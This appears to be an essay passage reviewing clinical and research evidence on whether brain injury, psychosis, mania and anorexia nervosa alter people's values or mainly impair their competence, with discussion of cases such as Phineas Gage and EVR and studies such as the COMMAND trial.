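Most of what we know about Gage's character comes from his doctor, John Harlow. Harlow wrote that Gage had been an efficient, persistent and popular foreman before the accident. Afterwards, by Harlow's account, he was erratic and profane, showed little respect for others, resented advice that conflicted with his wishes, and made plans that he soon dropped. His employers refused to take him back, and friends said he was "no longer Gage". Harlow made these observations soon after the accident but did not publish them until 1868, after Gage had died.

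Later writers added to Harlow's account of Gage. *The neurobiology of moral sense* states that people advised women not to stay long in Gage's presence, a warning absent from Harlow's description. Others wrote that Gage mistreated his wife and children, though he had neither, or that he drank, brawled and could never hold a job. The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan traced these stories and found no support for them in the reports of anyone who had met Gage.

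Gage supported himself from 1851 until shortly before his death. For about seven years he drove stagecoaches in Chile, which meant grooming and harnessing the horses, collecting fares, and handling a team of six on a 13-hour journey over bad roads. A doctor who knew him there in 1858 and 1859 saw no mental impairment. Macmillan concluded that the worst changes had been temporary, and suggested that the fixed routine of the work helped Gage relearn what he had lost.

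Most of the changes Harlow listed concern planning and self-control. If a daily routine repaired them, they were probably losses of competence. Harlow recorded no cruelty or dishonesty and described Gage as very fond of children and animals. The case is therefore poor evidence that a brain injury can remove a person's concern for others.

### EVR and other adults

A patient known as EVR is a better documented example. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio first reported his case in 1985, and Schneider and Koenigs (2017) summarise it in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*. EVR had been prudent and responsible until he was 35, when surgeons removed a brain tumour and left him with damage to the ventromedial cortex on both sides. He then became too unreliable and disorganised to keep his job, and went bankrupt in an ill-advised business venture. His long marriage ended, a relationship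 with a disreputable partner soon failed, and he had to move in with his parents. Yet he scored normally or better on nearly every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and executive function. He could also state social and moral norms and solve social problems described to him by researchers.

Damasio's group devised a gambling task to find out what the standard tests were missing. Players draw cards from four decks. The two bad decks pay $100 per card but carry $1,250 in penalties for every ten cards, a net loss of $250. The two good decks pay only $50 per card but carry $250 in penalties for every ten cards, a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually move to the good decks and begin to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad one. Patients with ventromedial damage keep drawing from the bad decks and do not sweat beforehand. They presumably want to win as much as anyone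 else, so this looks like lost competence.

The damage also makes simple preferences less consistent. Schneider and Koenigs describe experiments in which patients chose between pairs of foods, colours or famous people. A patient might prefer the first item to the second and the second to the third, but then choose the third over the first. This pattern suggests trouble keeping to any order of preference rather than the adoption of a new one. If the same trouble affected larger priorities, EVR's life could have fallen apart without his acquiring any new values, but experiments on simple preferences can't show that this happened.

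There is also evidence that these patients lose concern for others. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007), a neuropsychologist used interviews and relatives' reports to rate six patients injured as adults. Five had severely impaired empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth had mild to moderate impairments. Poor reasoning is unlikely to be the whole cause. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* (Williams, Wood and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of 89 people with various traumatic brain injuries, in which 60.7 per cent reported low emotional empathy, compared with 31 per cent of healthy people. Their empathy was unrelated to their verbal ability, mental flexibility or executive function.

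Even so, Greene and Haidt (2002) point out that patients like EVR are more likely to hurt themselves than to hurt others. These patients seem to keep their knowledge of social norms and many of their old habits, while the feelings that used to motivate them grow weaker.

This comparison depends on knowing what the patient was like before the damage. EVR had a long record of responsible conduct, but researchers often have only a relative's memory of someone who has since become difficult to live with. *When Do Korsakoff Patients Justify Immoral Behaviors?* found that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder usually caused by heavy drinking and poor nutrition, reasoned less maturely about moral problems than healthy people did. But the patients who reasoned least maturely also reported more delinquency before their illness, so part of the difference may predate the brain damage.

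### Injury in early childhood

In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa described two adults whose prefrontal cortex had been injured before they were 16 months old. One, a woman of 20, was run over by a vehicle at 15 months. She seemed to recover within days, but from the age of three she hardly responded to punishment. She later stole from her family and from shops, lied constantly, attacked people, and was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. The other, a man of 23, had lost part of his right frontal lobe when surgeons removed a tumour at three months. He ran up debts, stole, assaulted people, and ignored the child he had fathered, and like the woman he expressed no guilt.

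Both patients performed normally on tests of general intellectual ability but failed the gambling task, as patients injured in adulthood do. They had grown up in stable, middle-class homes with siblings who behaved normally, so poor parenting is unlikely to explain their behavior.

Unlike EVR, the two patients also did badly at reasoning about moral problems in the laboratory. In one problem, a man can save his wife's life only by stealing a drug. The patients reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, which is typical of ten-year-olds. Anderson's group suggested that they might never have acquired the social knowledge that adults with later injuries retain. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the test measures how people justify an answer, and someone can know that theft is forbidden without being able to explain why. Both patients also clumsily tried to cover up their misdeeds,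 so they must have known that other people would object.

Two cases could easily be unrepresentative, so Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues (*Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex*, 2009) examined all seven patients in the Iowa registry whose focal prefrontal damage occurred between the prenatal period and 62 months of age. These apparently included the original two. Six had severe social impairments, and five of those six had broadly normal intelligence. Seven people with childhood injuries elsewhere in the brain did not show this combination.

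The seventh prefrontal patient, a nine-year-old girl, was doing well at school and had only occasionally threatened or attacked her siblings. She had been injured at 62 months, later than any of the others. Her case suggests that the damage does not always lead to antisocial behaviour, although problems may emerge only when a child grows up and faces greater social demands (*Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality*). The neuropsychologist who rated the patients knew the purpose of the study. The registry may also miss people who recovered well, since they have less reason to see a neurologist years later.

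Poor self-control cannot explain everything these patients do. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes B.W., a 14-year-old boy whose left ventromedial cortex had developed abnormally before birth. One night his father restrained him to protect a sibling, and the next day B.W. crept up on his father and hit him on the head with a wrench. Because he waited a day to take revenge, the attack was not simply a failure to restrain an impulse. He also scored 9 on a parents' questionnaire about callous and unemotional behaviour, while the three siblings tested each scored 1. But B.W. had epilepsy too, and surgeons later found abnormal cells in his left amygdala, a structure important for emotion, so the frontal malformation may not be the only cause.

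### Why age at injury matters

The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) describes a more direct comparison by Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues. They gave patients 50 invented scenarios, including some in which a person could gain by breaking a moral rule or hurting somebody, such as an annoying boss. Patients injured before age five approved of such acts most often, followed by those injured between 8 and 17. Patients injured between 30 and 60 rarely approved, much like healthy people. The patients came from the same registry as Anderson's, so some of this new evidence is about the same few people.

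The researchers' explanation starts with how a child learns not to be selfish. When a small child grabs a toy, the other child cries and a parent scolds. A child with an intact ventromedial cortex comes to associate grabbing with the bad feeling that followed, and after many such episodes the thought of grabbing is itself unpleasant. By adulthood the basic rules are well established, and other parts of the brain can probably supply them, so an injury at 40 weakens the person's feelings but leaves the rules in place. After an injury at age one, scolding never has its usual effect, and the child may reach adulthood without the ordinary reluctance to hurt people for personal gain.

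The life histories fit this account. The woman injured at 15 months was largely unresponsive to punishment, and B.W.'s parents described a "cause and effect problem" in which he repeated an offence the day after they punished him for it. The account is still partly conjecture, because nobody has followed a group of such children from the time of injury and measured what they learn from each kind of feedback.

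People injured early still seem to care somewhat about others. They approved of minor wrongs that help somebody else, such as lying to save people from physical harm, about as often as the comparison groups did. Taber-Thomas and colleagues infer that these patients appreciate other people's welfare but give it too little weight against their own interests. If people reveal their values in trade-offs, as Schwartz argues, this is a difference in values. In someone injured as a baby, however, the injury prevented a value from developing rather than changing an existing one.

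### Sacrificial dilemmas

In a sacrificial dilemma, a person can save several people only by harming one. Koenigs and colleagues gave such dilemmas to their six patients with ventromedial damage, 12 healthy people, and 12 people with damage to brain areas less important for emotion. Of their 50 scenarios, 18 had no moral content and 11 involved impersonal moral choices, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The other 21 involved personally harming somebody. Eight of these were easy, such as whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of raising it, and 13 were hard, such as whether to smother a baby to save a group of people.

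The three groups responded similarly to the impersonal scenarios, and every patient rejected the harmful act in all eight easy ones. The groups differed only on the hard scenarios, where the patients' odds of answering "yes" were 4.7 times those of the healthy group (p = 0.05) and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group (p = 0.02). The thought of doing the harm probably upsets these patients less, as Capitani and colleagues argued about frontotemporal dementia. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients rely on explicit rules instead, and the rule in favour of saving more lives often prevails. No such rule favours the harm in the easy scenarios, so the patients reject it.

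*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports how five men with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain responded to the same scenarios. The men had poor memories but normal reasoning and language. They accepted the harmful act in 33.8 per cent of the hard dilemmas, compared with 65.0 per cent for 11 healthy men. They also sweated more than the healthy men in every type of scenario, including one about harvesting turnips, so the thought of killing was not the only cause of their arousal.

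Afterwards, the healthy men typically said they had pictured the scene, recoiled from the killing, and then considered the lives it would save. Most of the patients had not pictured the hard dilemmas in particular detail and had relied on a gut feeling that harming anyone was wrong. McCormick and colleagues suggest that the patients based their judgments on their first emotional reaction because they could not easily imagine the consequences.

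The two experiments seem to show opposite effects, but their healthy groups also differed greatly. Koenigs's patients said "yes" to 70.5 per cent of the hard dilemmas, close to the 65.0 per cent for McCormick's healthy men. For Koenigs's patients, the odds of saying "yes" were 0.705 ÷ 0.295, or about 2.4. Dividing by the odds ratio of 4.7 gives estimated odds of about 0.5 for Koenigs's healthy group, or roughly one "yes" in three, which is about the same as the rate for McCormick's hippocampal patients. The comparison within each study is still valid, but the size of either effect is very uncertain because each study had only five or six patients and the healthy groups differed so much.

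Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is also hard to separate from damage to the hippocampus. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, point out that damage to either region can cut the connections between them. Four of Koenigs's six patients had suffered burst aneurysms, which often cause this kind of damage, and two of the six had abnormally low memory scores.

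### Whether a changed answer is a changed value

Suppose a woman would have refused to smother the baby before her injury and now says she would do it. She may have come to care more about the number of lives saved, or she may have the same priorities but no longer feel the horror that used to stop her. The wording of the question does not help distinguish these possibilities, because the researchers asked "Would you…?" and a person can predict that they would do something without thinking it right.

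Other evidence counts against the idea that patients with ventromedial damage have adopted a utilitarian outlook, in which the right act is the one that does the most good overall. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Koenigs and colleagues report that such patients reject unfair offers unusually often, apparently out of anger. A utilitarian would accept, since a rejection leaves both players worse off. The patients' judgements are also unusual when nobody has to be sacrificed. Young, Bechara and colleagues found in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent* (2010) that nine patients injured as adults had trouble judging people's intentions to cause harm, which a new concern for the greater good would not explain.

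McCormick's patients with hippocampal damage show even more clearly why values shouldn't be inferred directly from dilemma answers. A reduced ability to imagine consequences, which is a loss of competence, can explain their answers even if they care about the five people on the track as much as they ever did. One could test this by showing them a film of each outcome and asking again. If they then answered like healthy people, their values had probably not changed. For patients with ventromedial damage, a better test would be whether they still defend the sacrifice after thinking it over, and whether they also put the greater number first when they bear the loss themselves.

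## Psychosis

People with psychosis lose touch with reality, usually through delusions (beliefs held stubbornly on very poor grounds) or hallucinations, such as hearing voices. Psychosis occurs in schizophrenia, in schizoaffective disorder, which combines it with severe mood disturbances, and in some episodes of mania and depression. People may shun their families, injure themselves or, much more rarely, attack someone while psychotic. The damage from a brain injury or dementia is usually permanent, but psychosis often lifts, so people can later say whether they stand by what they did.

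### Two explanations of changed conduct

Psychosis might replace a person's values, or it might leave them largely in place and give the person false beliefs to act on. Suppose a man who has always been close to his brother changes the locks and refuses to let him in. He may have stopped caring about his family. Or he may have the Capgras delusion, the belief that an identical-looking impostor has replaced a friend or relative, and think he is keeping out a stranger.

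If the man's values have changed, he will probably be cold towards his sister too. He will also keep his distance, and defend doing so, even after he accepts that the man at the door is his brother. If a false belief explains his behaviour, he should treat his sister as he always did, and he may worry about where his real brother has gone. He should open the door once the delusion fades, and his moral judgements on matters unrelated to impostors should be normal.

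On the second hypothesis, a deluded man can act on values he fully endorses. The hierarchical conception of autonomy holds, roughly, that people govern themselves when they act on desires they endorse. *Delusions and Personal Autonomy* (Ayob, 2019) argues that delusions do not necessarily impair autonomy in this sense. The man with the new locks wants to keep intruders out and approves of wanting it, but he has lost some competence because he is wrong about who is outside.

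It can be hard to tell whether someone really holds a delusional belief. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (2003), in *Towards Humanism in Psychiatry*, describes "double bookkeeping", in which a patient says that the staff are poisoning the food and then happily goes to lunch. If that patient later hit a nurse, we could not assume that the belief about poison was the reason.

Some delusions also concern values rather than facts. Glover cites a patient of the psychiatrist K. W. M. Fulford who had forgotten to give his children their pocket money and thought this "the worst sin in the world". The man was right about what he had done, but he gave a trivial lapse enormous weight. His case doesn't fit either hypothesis well, because he evidently still cared about being a good father but could no longer apply that value sensibly.

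### Moral motives in violent acts

Most people with psychosis are not violent. *Moral cognition, the missing link between psychotic symptoms and acts of violence* (O'Reilly, O'Connell and colleagues, 2019) reports that people with schizophrenia are ten times more likely than the general population to commit homicide, but account for fewer than one in ten homicides. They are fourteen times more likely to be victims of violence than to be arrested for it.

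O'Reilly and colleagues studied 55 of the 94 patients at Ireland's only forensic psychiatric hospital. All 55 had schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder and had committed a violent act before admission, and about half had killed someone. Courts had found 42 of them not guilty by reason of insanity. Their average score on a battery of cognitive tests was 26, which is 2.4 standard deviations below the norm of 50.

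For each act, a psychiatrist who had testified at the patient's trial rated how well five kinds of moral thought reflected the patient's thinking at the time. The five kinds come from moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop. Fifty-one of the patients also rated their own acts.

| Moral concern | Clearly present, according to psychiatrists | Clearly present, according to patients |
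|---|---|---|
| Injustice | 64% | 47% |
| Betrayal | 55% | 45% |
| Obedience to authority | 31% | 35% |
| Impurity or disgust | 25% | 20% |
| Preventing suffering | 20% | 39% |

The psychiatrists judged at least one of these concerns clearly present in 54 of the 55 acts, and the patients in 45 of their 51.

The false-belief hypothesis best explains cases in which patients acted to prevent suffering. O'Reilly and colleagues cite an earlier study of mothers with psychiatric illnesses who had killed a child. The researchers classed the motives of just over half the mothers as altruistic, and most of these motives were psychotic, such as a belief that the child would otherwise face torture. A mother could act on such a belief while loving her child as much as ever.

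Injustice and betrayal were much more common motives in the Irish study, and a false belief explains less of the violence in these cases. Most people do not think that even a real betrayal justifies serious violence. So when a man attacks a relative for an imagined betrayal, his old values and his delusion do not fully explain the attack. Anger and poor self-control are likely factors, since the researchers classed 69 per cent of the acts as mainly reactive, meaning impulsive and emotional rather than planned.

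Delusions alone also do not explain why some patients were more violent than others. Forty-one of the 55 patients had delusions of persecution at the time of the act, but these were associated with homicide only when the patient also felt betrayed. Each extra point on the six-point betrayal scale was associated with 39 per cent higher odds that the act was a homicide, even after adjustment for cognitive scores.

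The figure of 54 out of 55 is less impressive than it looks. The form gave the psychiatrists five chances to find a moral motive in each act and had no category for selfish motives. They made their ratings in retrospect, after testifying about the patient's state of mind, and patients have an obvious reason to remember their motives as moral. O'Reilly and colleagues point out that a sense of injustice or betrayal also lies behind many homicides by people without psychosis, so finding it in these patients tells us little about their illness.

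The study had no comparison group of patients who had never been violent, so it cannot establish that moral thoughts make violence more likely. It also did not measure the patients' values before they became ill. The cognitive scores are a poor guide to how patients were thinking when they were violent, because they were 32 on average at the time and 40 when they were studied. O'Reilly and colleagues warn against concluding that most psychotic patients who are violent act for moral reasons. Their results suggest that people with severe cognitive impairments can still have moral motives, but not that these motives come from values the patients held before they became ill.

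### When voices give orders

Command hallucinations are voices that tell the hearer to do something. They are useful for comparing the two hypotheses because the orders often conflict with what the person used to care about. If psychosis had replaced the person's values, the person would have no particular reason to resist the worst orders most.

*Clinical Correlates of Compliance, Appeasement and Resistance in Command Hallucinations* (Medas and Georgiades, 2026) reviews 56 studies of how people respond to voices that give them commands. About half of psychiatric patients who hear voices hear commands, although estimates range from 18 to 89 per cent. In one of the studies, 48 per cent of those who heard commands had complied fully and 21 per cent had resisted. The other 31 per cent had complied in part or tried to appease the voice, for example by doing something milder than it demanded.

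In the 1990s, Paul Chadwick and Max Birchwood interviewed 26 people who heard voices, and found that the content of a command can greatly affect whether the hearer obeys it. Fourteen of the voices gave only mild commands, and the hearers obeyed all but one of these voices, though reluctantly if they thought the voice was malevolent. The other twelve gave life-threatening commands, which every hearer was resisting when interviewed. Ten of these twelve also gave mild commands, which the hearers obeyed at least occasionally, apparently to placate the voice.

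People also seem more reluctant to harm others than to harm themselves. In a British study, 35 patients were more willing to obey commands to hurt themselves than commands to hurt others. One man thought the devil was ordering him to attack a member of staff, and injured himself instead, hoping this would be enough. In another study, of 49 people, partial compliance was more common with commands to harm others than with commands to harm oneself. A woman in Norway partly complied with voices telling her to throw herself into the winter sea by taking a cold shower.

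The man who injured himself clearly still cared about not hurting other people, enough to accept serious harm to himself. But there may be other reasons for the general pattern besides concern for others. Attacking somebody risks retaliation and arrest. Many people who hear voices are also depressed, and may obey an order to hurt themselves partly because they already want to.

Other studies are less reassuring. John Junginger's American study of 44 patients found that the danger of a command affected compliance less than one might expect, although his later study of 93 patients found that they were more likely to obey less dangerous commands. Among 32 men in British forensic services whose voices told them to harm others, a high proportion had obeyed at some point. The proportion is high partly because people who resist such commands are less likely to end up in a forensic hospital.

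People's beliefs about the voice also affect whether they obey it. In the study of 35 patients, those who thought the voice meant well were more likely to comply with both harmless and severe commands. A later study of 32 patients did not find this, but those who complied thought the voice was more powerful. A third study, also of 32 people, found that believing the voice was all-powerful and being impulsive each independently predicted obeying harmful commands. Both predictors are failures of competence, the first in forming accurate beliefs and the second in self-control.

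### The COMMAND trial

If people obey because they overestimate the voice's power, correcting that belief should reduce compliance. A British trial called COMMAND tested this in 197 people, most of whom had recently acted on harmful commands. The commands they heard were more often to harm themselves than to harm others, and all of the participants were taking antipsychotic medication. The researchers randomly assigned 98 people to cognitive therapy plus their usual care and 99 to usual care alone.

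The therapy consisted of up to 25 sessions over nine months. Therapists helped patients examine the evidence for their beliefs that they had no control over the voice, that it knew everything about them or could predict the future, and that it could carry out its threats if they disobeyed. The therapists did not try to persuade patients that hurting people was wrong.

Over the follow-up, 28 per cent of the therapy group fully complied with a harmful command, compared with 46 per cent of the others. *The COMMAND trial of cognitive therapy to prevent harmful compliance* (Birchwood, Dunn and colleagues, 2017) gives an odds ratio of 0.45, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.88. The percentages give a similar ratio, since the odds of complying were 0.39 (0.28 ÷ 0.72) with therapy and 0.85 (0.46 ÷ 0.54) without it. The therapy therefore roughly halved the odds of harmful compliance,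 while the proportion of people who complied fell by about two fifths.

The false-belief hypothesis predicts this result. Someone who obeys a voice because it threatens to kill their family is like a bank clerk who opens the safe for an armed robber. Nobody would say that the clerk's values had changed, and the clerk would stop cooperating on learning that the gun was a toy.

It is less certain that the therapy worked by changing beliefs. At nine months, Birchwood and colleagues measured how powerful patients thought the voice was, then estimated how much of the effect on compliance at 18 months came through changes in this belief. The odds ratio was 0.76 for the part that came through beliefs about power and 0.53 for everything else. Multiplied together, these give a total of about 0.40, which differs slightly from 0.45 because this analysis adjusted for more variables. On a logarithmic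 scale, the belief part accounts for about 30 per cent of the total effect.

Birchwood and colleagues conclude that beliefs about power mediated the effect, and the confidence interval for that part (0.46 to 0.94) excludes the possibility of no effect. But the interval for the rest of the effect runs from 0.22 to 1.50, so the true share could be much larger or smaller than 30 per cent. When they used only the single question about power, instead of a scale that also covers qualities such as confidence, respect and superiority, they could not demonstrate mediation. The patients may have gained confidence in standing up to the voice as much as they changed their minds about what it could do. They also spent many hours with a therapist, which the comparison group did not. None of these explanations requires a change in what the patients valued, but the trial did not measure their values, so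 it cannot rule out such a change.

### Whether value systems fall apart

Several researchers think that schizophrenia changes values more than the false-belief hypothesis implies. In *Does religious faith contribute to the preservation of personal value system*, Dvoinin, Kopeyko and colleagues (2025) review claims that patients' values narrow to a handful as the disease progresses and disappear entirely within about 40 years of falling ill. But they also cite research in which patients and healthy people had much the same top priorities, including love, family, health and friendship.

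In their own study in Moscow, they compared 24 Orthodox patients, 12 non-religious patients, 15 healthy believers and 14 healthy non-believers. The religious patients had believed in God long before they fell ill, and had been in remission for at least a year. Each participant spent about four hours comparing 16 statements, such as "Be healthy" and "Seek to be with God". The researchers kept asking why each distinction mattered until the participant had no further answer. They turned the final answers into scales, had the participant rate every statement on each scale, and calculated how strongly the ratings of different statements correlated.

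The religious patients' values were structured much like the healthy believers', with faith at the centre. The non-religious patients' values had no dominant theme, and the connections between them were fewer and weaker than in any other group. Dvoinin and colleagues conclude that schizophrenia tends to fragment people's values and that religious faith helps preserve them, perhaps because believers can see the illness as a trial that God has allowed.

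The evidence for fragmentation is weak. It comes from 12 people, and the researchers treated each scale as a separate observation, which makes the sample look larger than it was. Correlations between ratings also don't measure how much a person cares about anything. The non-religious patients' main themes were relatives and friends, health, the search for God and meaning, a career, and material comfort. These are mostly ordinary concerns, although the material comfort theme included some acceptance of aggression as a way to get it.

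Dvoinin and colleagues acknowledge that people with schizophrenia often give inconsistent ratings on this kind of test, and inconsistent ratings would produce the same weak correlations. The apparent fragmentation could therefore be a loss of competence. This would not explain why the religious patients' answers were so coherent, but with groups this small, the non-religious patients may have had more trouble with the task. People whose illness is less disruptive may also be more likely to keep their faith. Dvoinin and colleagues describe their work as a pilot study and accept that its design cannot establish causes.

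The psychiatrists Giovanni Stanghellini and Massimo Ballerini make a more direct case for changed values. Dvoinin and colleagues report that the pair found two attitudes in people with schizophrenia. Antagonomia is a choice to take an eccentric stand against conventional values. Idionomia is a sense of being radically unlike everyone else, which the person may experience as a gift or a calling to a higher understanding of the world.

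Someone who deliberately rejects convention for years, and gives reasons, has an unusual value, not merely a false belief. But the two attitudes may have different explanations. A woman who thinks God has given her a unique mission may be acting on religious values she has always held. A man whose neighbours avoid him may reject their conventions because of how they treat him, and might have done so without psychosis. Such attitudes may also be fairly uncommon. Dvoinin and colleagues cite one Russian estimate that a quarter of people with schizophrenia reject their society's values and norms.

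Psychosis can also reduce motivation, as well as add false beliefs. Glover describes how, between acute episodes, a person who used to be lively and friendly may become sullen and uninterested in others, and do little except half-watch television. This change need not come from a delusion. The person has not adopted new values either, and may still affirm the old ones, like the teacher who is ashamed of herself but stays in her chair.

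People can also revise their values as they come to terms with the illness. Glover discusses Simon Champ, who developed schizophrenia as a young man and later campaigned for others with the condition. Champ stopped judging his worth by whether he had a paid job, and decided that "real men do indeed cry". At 40 he felt he had "come home to myself, a self changed". He reached his new views by thinking about his life, much as other people do after a divorce or bereavement. Glover rightly warns against generalising from one unusually reflective man.

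### Moral judgement when symptoms are mild

If psychosis replaced people's values, we might expect some of the change to remain after the worst symptoms pass. In *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia*, Kronbichler, Stelzig-Schöler and colleagues (2021) tested 23 male patients and 32 healthy men. The patients were all on medication and had fairly mild symptoms. Each man read 24 short stories and rated how permissible the main character's action was, from 1 (completely forbidden) to 7 (completely permissible). In one story, Grace puts a white powder in her friend's coffee. Depending on the version, she thinks it is sugar or poison, and her friend lives or dies.

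Patients with schizophrenia and healthy men gave almost identical ratings, even though the patients scored lower on a test of general cognition (73 against 83) and on a questionnaire about empathy (34 against 42). Patients rated accidental killings 4.3 on average and healthy men rated them 4.4, while both groups rated failed attempts to kill 2.2 or 2.3. Unlike some patients with frontotemporal dementia, the patients with schizophrenia had no trouble taking intentions into account.

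The false-belief hypothesis predicts this combination of intact moral judgement and reduced abilities elsewhere. But the study was small, so only very large differences would have been easy to detect. The patients' judgements may also reflect knowledge of norms rather than concern for other people. Kronbichler and colleagues note that earlier research on moral judgement in schizophrenia gave mixed results, partly because some tests required verbal ability and abstract reasoning.

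A larger study in Beijing, *The effect of childhood trauma on moral cognition in patients with schizophrenia* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2024), found a considerable difference between 99 patients and 102 healthy people on two questionnaires. The patients averaged 87 points and the healthy group 113 on a questionnaire about moral foundations such as preventing harm, fairness and loyalty. On the other, about how central morality was to their identity, the averages were 62 and 71.

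Peng and colleagues describe this as impaired moral cognition, but the questionnaires mainly measure what people endorse. The patients scored 17 to 26 per cent lower on all six moral concerns in the first questionnaire, but both groups had the same leading priorities, with loyalty scored highest and preventing harm second. The patients may have cared less about morality in general, or they may just have given lower ratings, as Ben did in the example of Anna and Ben.

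Childhood trauma complicates the comparison further. Of the patients, 54 per cent had experienced abuse or neglect as children, compared with 4 per cent of the healthy group. After adjusting for trauma, Peng and colleagues still found a difference in moral foundations, but it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The gap between patients and healthy people was about 12 points among those with little trauma and 54 points among those with a lot. Some of the patients may therefore have had different values long before they became psychotic, and only a study that followed people from before the illness could separate the effects of trauma from those of psychosis.

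### Mania

Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy. It alternates with depression in bipolar disorder, which Glover calls by its older name, manic depression. People in a manic phase may go on enormous spending sprees or upend their lives in other ways. A woman who empties her children's college fund might believe she is about to become rich, or she might be unable to restrain an impulse she would normally control. She might also say sincerely that saving is for timid people.

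Glover points out that people with mood disorders sometimes swing between two states and give a different account of who they really are in each. He suggests relying on "deep endorsement", which is relatively stable and reflects the person's deeper values, rather than on the "shallow, breathless endorsement given only in a manic phase". By this standard, the woman's contempt for saving would not count as a new value if it disappeared with the mania.

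Judging a manic episode by what the person thinks once calm gives no weight to what they thought while manic. This is reasonable when the manic opinion is gone in three weeks, because values have to last. It is harder to justify when a mood lasts for years. A person with chronic depression may consistently affirm that nothing matters, and stability alone would not tell us whether this was a deep value or a symptom.

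Glover's main example is the psychologist Kay Redfield Jamison, who co-wrote a standard textbook on bipolar disorder and has the condition herself. In one psychotic episode she felt that she was flying past the rings of Saturn, and she missed the experience long afterwards. High doses of lithium controlled her moods but dulled her senses and thinking. A lower dose gave her back a clarity and intensity that she said had once been central to her normal temperament. She eventually concluded that she would choose to have the illness, because it had made her feel and love more deeply, but only if lithium were available.

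Jamison reached this view when she was well and knew how much harm the illness had done her, so it seems to be a deep endorsement. She valued intensity in her calmer periods too, which suggests that mania had exaggerated a value she already held. But her memoir doesn't show how common this is, and Glover notes that some people find their manic phases almost as troubling as their depressions. Giving the same people Schwartz's questionnaire during a manic phase and again after it would provide better evidence. Researchers would need to centre the scores, since someone in a manic phase might well say that every description was very much like them.

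## Anorexia nervosa and depression

False beliefs explain much of what people do during psychosis but less of what they do in anorexia nervosa, an eating disorder in which people dangerously restrict their food and intensely fear gaining weight. Many patients can describe the risks accurately, yet some refuse treatment and say that being thin matters more to them than their health or even their lives. Clinicians call anorexia egosyntonic, meaning that patients tend to endorse their symptoms on reflection and see them as fitting their own goals. Anorexia is the hardest psychiatric case for the view that illness damages competence and spares values, because it seems to damage some patients' values while leaving their competence intact.

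### What a capacity test measures

When a patient refuses treatment that could save their life, doctors may assess the patient's decision-making capacity, the legal and clinical standard for whether a person may decide about their own treatment. American doctors usually look for four abilities: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and communicating a choice (Harcarik, Kim and Millum, 2024, *The ability to value*). The standard research test is a structured interview called the MacCAT-T.

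Suppose a surgeon advises a man to have an infected foot amputated. The man understands the advice if he can explain that the infection will probably kill him without the operation. He appreciates it if he accepts that this is true of him, and does not think, say, that the surgeon has mixed up two patients' files. He can reason about it if he can compare life with one foot to the likely result of refusing. He must also be able to say what he has decided. He could do all of this and still refuse because he would rather die than lose a foot. The test measures his competence by how he reaches his decision, without assessing his values.

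The basic four criteria deliberately omit values, because if doctors could declare people incapable for having the wrong priorities, the right to refuse treatment would protect only patients who agreed with their doctors. Under English law, which uses similar criteria, an unwise decision does not by itself prove incapacity. Some accounts of capacity add values as a fifth criterion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* notes, but most discussions start from the basic four.

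### Interviews with patients

Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope, Anne Stewart and their colleagues gave the MacCAT-T to a small group of young women with anorexia and also interviewed them at length. The test found few problems with the women's decision-making, but in the interviews they described large changes in their values. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa*, which summarises this line of research, says that some patients adopt the values of the illness, so that being thin becomes more important than life, and some feel that anorexia is part of who they are. Others cannot bring themselves to choose recovery, or choose it but cannot act on the choice. *But I Don't Feel It*, a commentary on the interviews, notes that it was unusual for the MacCAT-T to miss a problem. In studies of dementia, depression and schizophrenia, it had classed more patients as impaired than other methods, such as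 doctors' judgement.

A larger study did find impairment. Isis Elzakkers and colleagues assessed 70 women who had been ill for almost nine years on average. The MacCAT-T classed 43 of them as having full capacity and 25 as having diminished capacity, according to *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance*. The clinicians' count was similar, at 46 and 24. So most of these severely ill women passed the test, but it did detect some effects of anorexia.

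In *Mental Capacity, Decision-Making and Emotion Dysregulation in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa*, van Elburg, Danner and colleagues (2021) report that the women with diminished capacity fell short mainly on appreciation. They define appreciation as the value patients assign to matters such as their illness or its treatment, but their examples are beliefs, such as "This risk applies to me". A woman who thinks she is exempt from a risk has a false belief, which is a failure of competence. *First, do no harm* describes such patients, who can list the dangers but do not see how these apply to them. A woman who accepts that she may die, but minds this less than gaining weight, has an unusual priority. An interviewer who used the broad definition could give both women a low score, so the study does not show how many of the 25 had changed values.

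### What patients say about their priorities later

For *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (2010), Tan, Stewart and colleagues interviewed 29 women aged 15 to 26 who had anorexia or had recently had it. All of them thought that doctors should override a patient's refusal if necessary to save her life. Many had resisted treatment but were grateful for it in hindsight. One hated to think that "just because I said 'no' I would have been left". Several argued that willingness to risk death usually results from the disorder and is not a patient's true or settled view.

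These accounts are good evidence that the priorities people have during the illness can be temporary. They are weaker evidence that the old priorities persisted throughout, since a woman might stop valuing her life while she is ill and come to value it again later. The sample may also overrepresent women who were grateful for treatment. The researchers recruited through treatment centres, and 26 of the 29 women were still receiving care, so the sample probably included few people who had rejected treatment for good.

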